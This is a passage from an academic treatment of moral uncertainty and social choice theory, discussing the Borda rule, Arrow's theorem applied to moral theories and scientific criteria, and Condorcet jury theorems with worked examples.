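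*Cancellation* is the condition that selects the Borda rule. Under Cancellation, if a person thinks, for every pair of options, that each is equally likely to be the better one, then all her options are equally appropriate. Suppose she has credence 0.5 in a theory that ranks A over B over C, and 0.5 in one that ranks C over B over A. If first, second and third place earn a, b and c points, A and C each average (a + c)/2, and B gets b. Cancellation requires these scores to be equal, so b must be exactly halfway between a and c. No merely ordinal theory supports this equal spacing.

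MacAskill and colleagues consider the objection that B might be the best choice because it is a safe middle option. They reply that this would be the ordinal equivalent of risk aversion, and that someone who is risk-neutral when she can maximise expected choiceworthiness should be risk-neutral here too. But a risk-neutral person weighs differences in value by their probability, and merely ordinal theories have no such differences. If she thought that second-best options were usually nearly as good as the best, she could prefer B without being risk-averse. The reply also fits badly with their argument for Julia's retrial, where they gave weight to her certainty that a retrial was at least second best. B is also certain to be at least second best, but under Cancellation this gives it no advantage over A and C.

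Cancellation is more attractive in an election than under moral uncertainty. If equal numbers of voters are on each side of every contest, declaring a tie gives each voter's preference the same weight as that of someone who disagrees with her. Without voters to treat equally, the condition has much less support. The appeal of Pareto and Updating Consistency does not depend on elections in this way.

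The case for *Contraction Consistency* is also stronger for moral theories than for voters. This condition forbids switching to a different option just because an unchosen one becomes unavailable, and MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that the Borda rule violates it. With Jane's original credences, the rule selects A and ranks C last. If C becomes impossible, the totals are 18 for D, 16 for A and 14 for B, so under the rule Jane should switch to D. When people vote, a third option may reveal how strongly they prefer one option to another, which can excuse the switch, but merely ordinal theories contain no such information. The switch also lets Jane mislead herself, because if she is already inclined to bomb the hospital, she can get that answer by keeping C on her list.

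Arrow's theorem, however, implies that any rule that meets the related independence condition, satisfies Pareto and gives a complete ranking is a dictatorship. Anyone who insists on all three therefore has a reason to return to My Favourite Theory.

### Choices made one after another

Gustafsson once defended My Favourite Theory, but rejects it, along with every rule that avoids comparing value between theories, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022). Gustafsson considers what happens when someone follows such a rule as her credences change. Suppose she has credence 0.5 in each of two theories and is about to read an argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 0.6, but she doesn't know which. The choice she faces afterwards depends on which theory the argument favours.

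| Argument favours | Option | Value on Theory 1 | Value on Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | Up | 5 | 1 |
| Theory 1 | Down | 4 | 4 |
| Theory 2 | Up | 1 | 5 |
| Theory 2 | Down | 4 | 4 |

If the argument favours Theory 1, Up has a Borda score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and Down has a score of −0.2, so she goes up. She also goes up if the argument favours Theory 2. My Favourite Theory, My Favourite Option, Lockhart's principle and variance voting all give the same result when applied only to the available options.

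If Theory 1 is true, the argument has a 0.6 chance of favouring it. Always going up then has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on Theory 1, compared with 4 for always going down. The calculation for Theory 2 is the same. So before she reads the argument, she can be certain that the rule will lead her to follow a plan with a lower expected value than one she could have followed, whichever theory is true. If the argument shifts her credences by ε, always going up has an expected value of 3 + 4ε on each theory, which is less than 4 whenever ε is below 1/4.

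Gustafsson argues that 0.6 is the right number to use here, because evidence is more likely to favour a theory if the theory is true. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would sometimes fail a test that ignored this connection, even when the theories were fully comparable. One could object that the number should be 0.5, since before she reads the argument she thinks it equally likely to favour either theory, but this would make always going up look even worse, at 3.

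It may also seem strange that her options depend on which theory the argument favours. Gustafsson therefore gives a second case, in which a random event determines which of two choices she faces, regardless of what she learns. One choice includes an option worth 7 on Theory 1 and 1 on Theory 2, and the other includes an option with those values reversed. In both, she can instead take an option worth 6 on each theory. If her credences shift as before, following the rules gives her an expected value of 5.3 on each theory, when she could have had 6.

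The problem arises because the rules don't compare stakes. Without that comparison, each choice is just a disagreement between two theories, one of which is slightly more credible. It is hard to see how such a rule could do anything but follow the more credible theory, and following it each time produces the inferior plan.

She could avoid this by ranking whole plans at the start and keeping to the best one. The Borda rule would then select the plan of always going down, which is second best on both theories. Gustafsson objects that she would have to ignore the new moral evidence when she acts, and that nothing explains why the moment when she made the plan should have special authority later. Making each choice depend on the original set of plans would also let options that are no longer possible affect what she should do now. Comparing every possible option instead would leave most Borda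 scores undefined, because most options would have infinitely many others both above and below them.

A defender of the Borda rule can give a better answer: the theories in Gustafsson's cases have interval scales, which let him calculate expected values. His cases therefore count against variance voting, but not directly against the Borda rule, which MacAskill and colleagues reserve for merely ordinal theories.

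The same trouble can arise there too. Suppose the director of a research institute has credence 1/3 in each of three merely ordinal theories. She considers three studies, one at a time. One harms animals, another deceives its participants and another uses human embryos. Each theory treats a different one of these practices as worse than any loss of knowledge, and regards the other two studies as mildly worthwhile. Under the Borda rule, she approves every study, since two theories favour it and one opposes it. But each theory ranks approving none above approving all three. If she decided on all three together, the rule could not lead her to approve them all, because an option always scores lower than one that every theory ranks above it. The Borda rule therefore satisfies Pareto within each choice but can violate it over a series of choices.

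These results are not unfair to the theories. In Gustafsson's first case, the two theories start with equal credence and have an equal chance of determining the choice, and the outcome is equally bad according to both. A legislature that approved three projects in the same pattern might have an excuse, because each decision belonged to those who voted on it and no member controlled all three. The director makes every choice herself and can foresee the outcome, so her failure is one of rationality. In *Vive la Différence?*, Tarsney assumes the same standard for rules of this kind, including those he describes as "borrowed from voting theory". He acknowledges a rival view that how to act under moral uncertainty is itself a moral question. That view doesn't excuse the director either, since she has done worse than she could have on every moral theory she takes seriously.

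Gustafsson shows that maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem as long as the exchange rate between theories stays the same, even if it is arbitrary. In his first case, if a unit of value counts equally on both theories, the agent always goes down. If a unit on Theory 2 counts three times as much, she goes down when the argument favours Theory 1 and up when it favours Theory 2. This plan is worth 2.8 on Theory 1 and 4.6 on Theory 2, and no other plan is better on both. He doubts there is any non-arbitrary way to choose the rate. He argues that even if all theories shared a universal scale, there would be no reason to believe in one version of utilitarianism over another that differed only in how much everything mattered. He still thinks a consistent but partly arbitrary method might be the best available.

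For merely ordinal theories, this means inventing numbers for differences that aren't part of the theories. The director could assign −10 to the practice that is most wrong according to each theory and +1 to each study the theory supports. She would then reject all three studies. The Borda rule also uses invented numbers, but it assigns new ones for each set of options. In each of her choices, it treats the gap between approving and rejecting a study as equal on all three theories, so a grave wrong on one theory counts for no more than a slight benefit on another.

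## Scientific criteria and other voters that are not people

Philosophers have applied Arrow's theorem to several kinds of "voters" that are not people. They have argued most about the choice between scientific theories, where the voters are criteria such as simplicity. Like moral theories, these criteria have no interests and no claim to fair treatment, so anyone who imposes Arrow's conditions on them needs other reasons for doing so.

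### Kuhn's criteria as voters

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, listed five standard criteria for judging a scientific theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He argued that two scientists could accept all five and still rationally choose different theories, because nothing settles how much weight each criterion should have. Kuhn thought there were too many acceptable ways to combine the criteria, but Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, argues that there may be none. Each criterion ranks the rival theories, much as a voter ranks candidates, and scientists need a rule that turns these rankings into an overall one. If there are at least three theories, no such rule meets Arrow's conditions.

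Okasha gives each condition a reason that doesn't depend on fairness. A theory that does better on every criterion is surely better overall, which supports Pareto. A comparison of two theories shouldn't depend on irrelevant facts about a third, and scientists need a verdict however the criteria rank the theories. Non-dictatorship, which rests on democratic ideals when the voters are people, is justified for criteria because every criterion is relevant.

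Okasha argues that even someone who cares only about accuracy should give simplicity some weight, because data contain errors. A very flexible theory can match every error in past observations and then predict new ones badly. This is a good argument for non-dictatorship against a strict empiricist, who might make fit with the data a dictator and use simplicity only to break ties. But it doesn't carry over to Julia, the judge, because fit and simplicity are both signs of accuracy, whereas her moral theories are rivals. If one of them is true, she couldn't improve on its ranking by consulting the others.

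Okasha escapes the impossibility with Sen's idea of giving the rule more information than rankings. The Bayesian method, for example, multiplies a theory's prior probability (how probable it was before the evidence came in) by its likelihood (how probable the evidence is if the theory is true). Suppose one theory has a prior of 0.6 and a likelihood of 0.2, and another has 0.3 and 0.5. The second wins by 0.15 to 0.12. If the second theory's likelihood were 0.3, the first would win by 0.12 to 0.09, although each criterion would still rank the two theories the same way. A rule that used only rankings would have to give the same result in both cases. Okasha proves that the Bayesian method escapes the impossibility because of this extra information, not because probabilities are confined to numbers between 0 and 1.

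Giving each theory an interval scale doesn't remove the impossibility if the scales can't be compared. Variance voting must therefore violate one of the conditions, and it violates independence, because adding an option changes how the method rescales each theory. Scales with a meaningful zero do help, provided that no value is negative, because percentage changes can then be compared across theories. This is why the Nash product needs no common unit once the disagreement point is fixed. Theories that only rank options have neither kind of scale.

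Stegenga, in a reply also titled *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, thinks that scientists can seldom make the comparisons this solution needs, and Okasha agrees that in many cases they can't. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts*, a later paper, proposes grading theories in shared terms instead of ranking them. Boyer Kassem (2026) also uses grades in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*. Moral theories seem to share terms of this kind, such as "permissible" and "gravely wrong". However, if Julia assumed that "gravely wrong" means the same degree of badness in every theory, she would already be making an intertheoretic comparison.

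### Rankings that could not have been different

Unrestricted domain requires a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings. Okasha uses the example of Bob, an elderly British voter who ranks Labour first and the Conservatives last, to illustrate why this makes sense for people. Bob could have moved to the right in middle age and reversed his ranking, and he would still have been the same person.

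Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, argues that if one theory is simpler than another, this couldn't have been otherwise, because it depends only on which theories they are. His example is a miniature science in which a theory is a set of possible worlds, and the only criteria are simplicity and fit with the data. In principle, two criteria can rank seven theories in more than 2.2 billion combinations, but at most 511 can arise in the example, one for each possible body of data. Morreau thinks it absurd to demand that a rule for combining rankings deal with the rest. Even some rankings by fit are impossible. A straight line is a special case of a parabola, so the best parabola always fits at least as well as the best straight line.

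Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, admits that he had overlooked this point. It applies even more widely to moral theories, because none of their rankings can vary. Suppose Julia hears that the crowd outside the court has gone home. Utilitarianism now ranks acquittal above conviction because acquittal has become a different option: "acquit Smith, and nobody dies" instead of "acquit Smith, and several people die in a riot". Once the options are fully described, utilitarianism can rank them in only one way. Bob could change his vote and remain the same voter, but a theory that ranked acquittal above conviction despite the riot would not be utilitarianism.

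Julia's credences can vary, though, which suggests a way to restore something like unrestricted domain. If each percentage point of her credence is a voter, a point that now belongs to utilitarianism could have belonged to another theory, and it is easy to find a theory for every ranking of her options. A theory that gives the most weight to ending a trial ranks retrial last and could rank either conviction or acquittal first. A theory that gives the most weight to careful procedure, followed by saving lives, ranks retrial first, then conviction, then acquittal. Together with the rankings of her three current theories, these make up all six rankings of three options without ties. Julia needs a rule that will still work if her credences change, so it should cover any mixture of these theories that she could come to believe.

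This makes independence more demanding, because Julia's ranking of conviction against acquittal must now depend only on her total credence in the theories that favour conviction, whichever theories those are. Morreau describes a similar trade-off when people treat the options in Arrow's framework as labels that can attach to different scientific theories on different occasions. He and Okasha both think this use of labels tends to cause confusion. In Julia's case I find the stronger condition fairly plausible, because merely ordinal theories can't favour conviction more or less strongly. To reject it, a defender of the Borda rule would have to explain why the number of options ranked between two others should matter.

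### Impossibility with a single set of rankings

Okasha still denies that Morreau has removed the threat, because an impossibility can arise even if only some combinations of rankings are possible. He considers the case in which only one ranking by simplicity is possible but any ranking by accuracy is. The economist John Weymark showed him that, if neither criterion produces ties, some rules satisfy the remaining conditions. But under these rules, a single criterion always decides at least one pair among any three theories. One such rule for three theories would let accuracy decide between the two simplest and always put the third last. Neither criterion is a dictator under this rule, but it is not a sensible balance of the two.

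The results relevant to moral theories use only one set of rankings. Economists began to prove them in the 1970s, after Paul Samuelson complained that Arrow's changing preferences had no bearing on what would be best for people with the preferences they actually have. Feldman and Serrano (2008), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, give two simple versions. Independence compares one set of rankings with another, so it has no content here. They replace it with a condition that social choice theorists call neutrality, here called *option neutrality* to distinguish it from the neutrality between moral theories that MacAskill and colleagues defend. If two disputes divide the voters into the same two sides, option neutrality requires that the same side win both. The theorems also assume that the voters disagree in certain ways.

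The version for two voters has a short proof using Julia's options. Suppose she divides her credence between the utilitarian theory, which ranks conviction first, retrial second and acquittal last, and the common-sense theory, which ranks retrial first, acquittal second and conviction last. Both theories rank retrial above acquittal, so by Pareto she must too. They disagree about conviction and retrial, which leaves three possibilities.

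- If she ranks conviction above retrial, the utilitarian theory prevails in this dispute, and by option neutrality in every other.
- If she ranks retrial above conviction, the common-sense theory prevails in every dispute.
- If she ranks them equally, conviction must be above acquittal, because retrial is. The utilitarian theory then prevails in one dispute, so it should have prevailed in the one that she called a tie.

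The third possibility contradicts itself, and in each of the others one theory is a dictator. The proof does not depend on how the theories would have ranked the options in other circumstances.

With more than two voters, Feldman and Serrano need a stronger form of option neutrality, under which extra support can't turn a winning side into a losing one. They also need more disagreement among the voters. An earlier theorem by Robert Pollak assumed that every possible pattern of rankings over three options occurs among the actual options, which for three voters means 36 patterns even without ties, but Feldman and Serrano need far fewer patterns. Morreau proves a related theorem for science and shows that twelve miniature theories can supply enough variety. Moral theories rank so many possible acts that they probably disagree in all the required ways, so the argument depends mainly on option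 neutrality and non-dictatorship.

Samuelson called option neutrality "anything but reasonable". He imagined two people with a box of 100 chocolates, each hungry enough to eat them all. If one person has the whole box, it seems better to move one chocolate to the other. But then the second person's preference has prevailed over the first's, and option neutrality requires it to prevail whenever they disagree, so it would be best to give the second person all 100. Feldman and Serrano reply that one could call the distributions before and after moving the one chocolate equally good, and that majority voting also satisfies option neutrality.

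Samuelson's chocolates example is a weaker objection when the voters are moral theories. Samuelson appeals to a view about fair shares that doesn't come from either person's preferences. Julia has no separate moral view to appeal to, because her beliefs about fairness are already part of the theories among which she divides her credence. If those theories are merely ordinal, she also can't say that one dispute matters more than another. Morreau points out that the relative importance of fit and simplicity may differ between ecology and physics, but Julia's credence in utilitarianism is the same whatever she has to decide.

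The Borda rule violates option neutrality. If Julia has credence 0.5 in each of the two theories, retrial scores 1, conviction 0 and acquittal −1. This result matches the common-sense theory on conviction versus retrial, but the utilitarian theory on conviction versus acquittal. In each case it matches the theory that ranks the two options two places apart, because the rule treats that gap as bigger than the other theory's gap of one place.

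Non-dictatorship is harder to defend here. When there is only one set of rankings, a voter counts as a dictator if the final ranking agrees with all of that voter's strict preferences, even by coincidence. In Julia's original case, with three theories, the Borda rule ranks retrial over acquittal over conviction. The common-sense theory ranks them in the same order, so it is technically a dictator, with a credence of only 0.34. This is not a problem, and Feldman and Serrano call such dictators innocuous, but they warn that other sets of rankings can produce harmful ones. For Julia, it would be worrying if a theory prevailed everywhere although she had no more credence in it than in its rival. That would favour a theory without a reason, which is a mistake even though theories cannot be oppressed.

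### Voters inside one person

Arrow's theorem also seems to pose a problem for a single person with conflicting values. Susan Hurley's 1985 paper *Supervenience and the Possibility of Coherence* discusses this problem. Supervenience is the principle that two options can't differ in value without also differing in some other respect. A full description of an act therefore fixes how kind and how honest it is. This means the same acts can't have every possible ranking by kindness and honesty, which undermines unrestricted domain just as Morreau's argument does for science.

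In a 1991 paper, Gregory Kavka argued that a person who judges options by several conflicting standards faces much the same difficulty as a society making a collective choice. The demand for a consistent overall ranking applies to both, and it may be stronger for one person than for a group. The case for non-dictatorship, which here means that no single standard may always decide the ranking, is weaker for an individual, because someone who never lets kindness outweigh honesty may be too rigid but doesn't deny anyone a vote.

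*The voting paradox … with a single voter?* (2020) describes how a voting cycle can arise when one person compares risky options. Suppose the payoffs of three gambles depend on which of three equally likely events occurs.

| Gamble | First event | Second event | Third event |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | £3 | £2 | £1 |
| Y | £2 | £1 | £3 |
| Z | £1 | £3 | £2 |

The gambles X, Y and Z offer the same chances of the same prizes, but X has a 2/3 chance of paying more than Y, Y of paying more than Z, and Z of paying more than X. Someone who always preferred the gamble more likely to pay more would therefore prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The events are the voters here, and taking a majority among them is a poor method because it ignores the amounts. Pairwise majority comparison uses moral theories in the same way, and its defenders can say only that merely ordinal theories have no amounts to ignore.

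Briggs (2010), in *Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes*, treats a person's possible future selves as the voters. Suppose a traveller must go to Aleppo or Damascus, and believes that an assassin who predicts people well is already waiting in whichever city he will choose. Each possible self, having chosen one city, would rather have chosen the other. Briggs argues that the standard decision theories all face counterexamples because such cases have the structure of voting paradoxes, and no voting rule has every property we want. In most decisions the selves agree, and all the plausible rules give the same answer.

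Pareto applies to these voters for much the same reason that it applies to moral theories. The traveller will become one of the selves whatever he does, so if they all prefer one act to another, he can be sure that he will prefer it too. Equal votes don't carry over in the same way, because citizens live together under the result of an election, while only one of the traveller's possible selves will ever exist, just as at most one of Julia's theories is true.

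### Which condition to give up

Arrow's theorem holds for anything that ranks options, so applying it to voters that aren't people requires no moral reasons. But it shows only that certain conditions conflict. Deciding which to give up requires knowing why each was worth having, and the reasons depend on the voters. A legislature would wrong its members by giving up non-dictatorship, but Julia can give it up if she has more credence in one of two merely ordinal theories than in the other.

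If she has equal credence in both theories, she has no reason to let either prevail, and she can't treat every dispute as a tie without violating Pareto. She could keep Pareto and option neutrality by giving up a complete ranking. She would then rank retrial above acquittal, as both theories do, and leave conviction unranked relative to both options. This rules out acquitting Smith but doesn't settle whether she should convict him or order a retrial.

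## Jury theorems and voting as a way of finding the truth

Some questions, such as whether a defendant committed murder, have answers that do not depend on how people vote. A voting rule can have an epistemic justification when it is used to answer such questions. In *Epistemic Democracy*, List and Goodin (2001) trace this justification to the way voting pools information.

The correct answer can depend on moral facts as well as empirical ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) adds that these facts need not be independent of human societies. Even if a society's shared understanding determined what was just, a vote could track it, as long as that understanding existed before the vote.

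### Condorcet's theorem

The basic result is Condorcet's jury theorem, which he published in 1785. It assumes that:

- there are two options, and exactly one is correct;
- every voter has the same competence p, the probability of choosing the correct option, and p is above 1/2;
- the voters are statistically independent, so learning that one is right doesn't change the probability that another is;
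- the option with more votes wins, and the number of voters N is odd, so there are no ties.

Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises as N increases and approaches 1. It is the sum of

[N! / (h! × (N − h)!)] × p^h × (1 − p)^(N − h)

over every h from (N + 1)/2 to N. Each term is the probability that exactly h voters are right, and the part in square brackets counts the ways of choosing those h voters. For three voters with competence 0.6, the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.36 × 0.4 = 0.432, and the chance that all three are right is 0.216, which makes 0.648.

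| Competence | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.753 | 0.979 | almost 1 |
| 0.51 | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.580 | 0.737 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.247 | 0.021 | almost 0 |

The theorem works for the same reason that a coin biased towards heads will almost certainly land heads more often than tails over many tosses. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right, the share who are right may be far from 60% in a small group, but it almost certainly exceeds 50% in a large one. If each voter's chance is below 50%, the majority in a large group is almost certain to be wrong for the same reason.

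These figures are the chances of a correct decision before the votes are counted. Afterwards, the margin matters more than the size of the group. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld 1983) includes a result that a bigger majority is more likely to be right. If both options were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are p/(1 − p) raised to the power of the margin. For voters with competence 0.6, a one-vote margin gives odds of 1.5, so a 51–50 majority is right with probability 0.6, the same as a single voter. A 60–41 majority is right with probability above 0.999. Large groups do better on average because they usually produce larger margins.

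### Voters who are not equally reliable

Adding voters can make a group less accurate if the new ones are less competent. Suppose one voter has competence 0.9 and two others have 0.6. A simple majority is right if the best voter and at least one other are right, or if only the best voter is wrong. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.792, so the group would do better to follow the best voter alone.

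The most accurate rule gives each voter a weight of

log(p / (1 − p)),

the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, explain that this holds if the votes are independent and the two options are equally likely beforehand. The formula follows from Bayes' rule. A vote for option A from someone with competence p multiplies the odds that A is correct by p/(1 − p), and a vote for option B divides them by the same number. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying odds, so the option with the higher weighted total is the one more likely to be correct.

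For the three voters above, the odds of being right are 9 to 1 for the best voter and 1.5 to 1 for each of the others. If the other two both disagree with her, the odds that she is right are still 9 to 2.25, a probability of 80%, so she should decide every case. Among Mulligan's doctors, the specialist only narrowly outweighs the two residents. Using natural logarithms, the specialist, with competence 0.85, has a weight of 1.73, while the residents, with competence 0.7, have 0.847 each, or 1.694 together.

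Weaker voters can still help when the best ones disagree. Shapley and Grofman consider a group in which two members are each right with probability 0.9 and three with probability 0.6. One of the strong members alone is right with probability 0.900, and a simple majority of the group with probability 0.877. With the best weights, the two strong members decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they don't. The group is then right with probability 0.927.

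A voter's weight depends only on her own competence, not on the number or competence of the other voters. At a competence of 0.5 the weight is zero, because her vote contains no information. At 0.4 it is negative, and the group should count her vote for one option as evidence for the other. If one option was more likely to be correct before the vote, the group should add the logarithm of its prior odds to its total.

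These weights require an estimate of each voter's competence. Past performance can provide one, but Grofman and colleagues also report a way to estimate competence when nobody knows which past answers were correct. If voters err independently and the majority is usually right, more competent voters agree with the majority more often. A teacher could use this to grade a true-false exam without an answer key. But if most of the class had learned from the same bad textbook, this method would give the highest marks to students who repeated its mistakes.

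### Errors that voters share

Suppose that half the time each voter forms an independent judgement, and half the time they all copy the same source. The independent judgements and the source are each right 60% of the time, so every voter still has competence 0.6. If P is the accuracy of a majority of independent voters, the accuracy of this group is

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × P.

That comes to 0.624 for three voters, about 0.68 for 11 and 0.79 for 101. It can never exceed 0.8, because everyone copies a wrong answer in a fifth of all cases.

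A secret ballot doesn't prevent this. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that voters who never influence each other can still make the same mistakes because they have heard the same witnesses, learned the same methods or rely on the same concepts. Considering only cases in which these shared influences are the same makes the independence assumption more plausible but the competence assumption less so. For example, among trials with a particular kind of convincing liar in the witness box, one juror's remaining errors may be independent of another's, but each juror is probably wrong, which violates the assumption that competence is above 1/2.

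A theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann avoids the problem by weakening the competence assumption. It requires competence to be, say, 0.7 at least as often as it is 0.3, and likewise for every other pair of values equally far from 1/2, rather than requiring jurors to be competent whatever the shared influences are. Majorities still become more accurate as the group grows, but their accuracy approaches a limit, which is the probability that the shared influences favour the truth plus half the probability that they favour neither side. When voters sometimes copy a source, the shared influences favour the truth if the voters judge independently (probability 0.5) or copy a correct answer (probability 0.3), so the limit is 0.8.

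Discussion among voters makes their judgements less independent, but it can make each of them more competent. If eleven independent voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 75.3% of the time. If discussion led all of them to the same opinion, that opinion would have to be right more than 75.3% of the time for the group to benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that discussion usually improves individual judgement, although it can spread misleading evidence.

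Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping voters who tend to err together into blocs and weighting each bloc by its accuracy as a whole. Suppose five of seven voters copy one source, the other two judge independently, and the source and both independent voters are each right 60% of the time. Under simple majority rule, the five always win, so the group is right 60% of the time. If the five count as one voter instead, the majority is drawn from three independent judgements and is right 64.8% of the time.

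Dependence can also improve a group's accuracy, if one voter's mistakes tend to occur when others are right. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, one of three voters is certain to be wrong, nobody knows which, and the other two are each right with a high probability. If that probability is 0.9, a voter chosen at random is right with probability 0.6. The majority is right whenever both of the good voters are, which has probability 0.81, compared with 0.648 for three independent voters who are each right with probability 0.6. But a unanimous verdict is always wrong, so the group would do slightly better, at 0.82, if it reversed unanimous verdicts and otherwise followed the majority. The confidence we should place in agreement therefore depends on why the voters agree.

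### More than two options

Procedural and epistemic democrats both naturally support majority rule when there are two options. With three or more, it can be extended in several ways. List and Goodin prove a version of the jury theorem for *plurality rule*, under which the option with the most first-place votes wins. They assume that voters are independent, that all have the same probabilities of choosing each option, and that each is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. The correct option is then more likely to win than any other, and its chance of winning approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

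A large electorate can choose the correct option even when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose each voter chooses the correct option with probability 0.4 and two wrong ones with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25. The correct option gets more votes than either wrong option with probability 0.410 among 11 voters, 0.692 among 101 and 0.965 among 1,001. But if the probability of choosing one of the wrong options rose above 0.4, a large electorate would almost certainly choose that option.

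List and Goodin also compare plurality with rules that use whole rankings. To generate each voter's ranking, they draw a first choice with the probabilities below, then a second choice from the remaining options in proportion to their probabilities. The Hare system repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, and the Coombs system repeatedly removes the one with the most last places. The table gives the probability that the correct option is the sole winner among 51 voters. The first number in each heading is the probability that a voter ranks the correct option first.

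| Rule | 0.51, 0.25, 0.24 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.972 | 0.666 |
| Pairwise majority | 0.991 | 0.740 |
| Borda | 0.994 | 0.760 |
| Hare | 0.989 | 0.737 |
| Coombs | 0.993 | 0.775 |

They conclude that the choice of rule makes little difference to finding the truth once the electorate is reasonably large. This conclusion fits the first column better than the second, where plurality is 11 percentage points behind Coombs. They count ties as failures and acknowledge other ways to generate the rankings.

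### Voting rules as estimates

A more systematic way to compare rules is to start with a model of how voters make mistakes. This *error model*, or noise model, gives the probability of every possible ballot for each possible correct answer. The *maximum likelihood estimate* is the answer that would make the actual ballots most probable. If all the answers were equally likely beforehand, it is also the answer most likely to be correct given the ballots.

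In Condorcet's error model for rankings, there is a correct ranking, and each voter puts each pair of options in the correct order with the same probability, above 1/2, independently of the other pairs. (A voter could then rank A over B, B over C and C over A, but this doesn't affect the method.) A ranking's likelihood increases with the number of pairwise judgements, across all voters, that agree with it, so the maximum likelihood estimate is the ranking with the fewest disagreements. Choosing that ranking is the *Kemeny rule*, named after the mathematician John Kemeny. Condorcet solved the problem for two and three options, and Peyton Young gave the general solution two centuries later.

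Suppose five doctors rank three treatments. Three rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A, the same pattern as the friends' rankings of Thai, Italian and Indian food. Each doctor makes three pairwise judgements, for a total of 15.

| Possible correct ranking | Judgements that agree with it |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 11 |
| B, A, C | 10 |
| B, C, A | 9 |
| A, C, B | 6 |
| C, A, B | 5 |
| C, B, A | 4 |

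The most likely ranking puts A first, whatever the value of p. A is also the Condorcet winner, since three of the five doctors prefer it to each alternative. But A is not always the treatment most likely to be best. The probability that B is best is the sum of the probabilities of the two rankings that put B first. If all six rankings were equally likely beforehand and p is 0.55, B is best with probability 0.44 and A with probability 0.40. If p is 0.8, A is best with probability 0.76. A becomes more likely than B to be best when p rises above about 0.594.

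When p is only slightly above 1/2, no single ranking is much more probable than the others, so B benefits from coming first in two fairly probable ones. B is also the Borda winner, as Italian food was among the friends. In general, the option most likely to be best is the Borda winner when p is close enough to 1/2, and the Condorcet winner, if there is one, when p is close enough to 1. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, therefore corrects Condorcet's claim that an option that beats every other by a majority is always the most likely to be best, but defends his method for estimating the whole ranking. A group that wants a ranking may need a different rule from a group that only wants a winner, even with the same ballots and the same kinds of errors.

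Conitzer and Sandholm (2005), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, reverse the problem by starting with familiar rules and looking for an error model that would make each one a maximum likelihood estimator. They require voters to err independently and with the same probabilities. Without the independence requirement, every rule would qualify, because one could assume that voters never cast a combination of ballots on which the rule gives the wrong answer.

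Every scoring rule qualifies, including plurality and Borda. To estimate a winner, Conitzer and Sandholm assume that the probability of a ballot doubles with each additional point it gives to the correct option. With three options, this gives the following probabilities.

| Place of the correct option | Plurality points | Probability | Borda points | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 4/7 |
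| Second | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 2/7 |
| Third | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/7 |

Because the voters are independent, we multiply the probabilities of their ballots. Multiplying powers of two adds their exponents, which here are the points, so the option with the most points is the maximum likelihood estimate. Under the Borda model, the five doctors' ballots are twice as probable if B is the best treatment as if A is. Replacing the two in the model with any other number above 1 would give the same winner.

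Other rules fail a simple test, which is that if two groups of voters separately produce the same estimate, their combined ballots should produce it too. The combined ballots can't make a different answer more likely, because the shared estimate already maximises the probability of each group's ballots, and so maximises the product. This gives an epistemic reason for reinforcement, the condition that no Condorcet extension satisfies. Conitzer and Sandholm show that the Hare system also fails it as a way to choose a winner. In their example, one group has 13 voters, of whom six rank B over A over C, four rank A over B over C, and three rank C over A over B. C is eliminated first, and A then beats B by 7 to 6. A second group of 13 has the same rankings with B and C swapped, so A wins there too. But in the combined group, A has only eight first places, against nine each for B and C, and is eliminated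 first.

The Hare system does qualify as a maximum likelihood estimate of the whole ranking, under a different error model. Several methods based on pairwise majorities, including the Simpson–Kramer method from the example of the military commander, fail the test for both winners and rankings. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) combines the test with an older theorem by Young to prove a stronger result. If a rule for selecting winners treats all options alike, is continuous, and is a maximum likelihood estimate under some model of independent errors, it must be a scoring rule. Continuity means roughly that enough copies of one set of ballots can outweigh any other set.

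This supports the Borda rule, but plurality has the same kind of support. Showing that some error model supports a rule doesn't show that voters make errors in that way. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) suggests that if only a contrived model supports a rule, it may be possible to modify the rule so that a more plausible model supports it.

A scoring rule is easy to modify when the probability of a ballot depends only on where it places the correct option. The points for each place should then follow the logarithm of the probability that the correct option appears there, much as a voter's weight follows the logarithm of her odds of being right. The Borda rule's equal steps are right if each step down the ballot reduces that probability by the same factor. In List and Goodin's case with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the correct option comes first on 40%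 of ballots, second on about 34% and last on about 26%. If last place earns nothing, second place should earn about 65% as many points as first. Borda gives it 50% and plurality gives it nothing, which helps explain why Borda did better. If voters usually put the correct option first or last and rarely second, second place should earn fewer points than last. Using equal steps for human voters therefore assumes a particular pattern of mistakes, which one could check using questions whose answers later became known.

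## Whether jury theorems apply to moral theories

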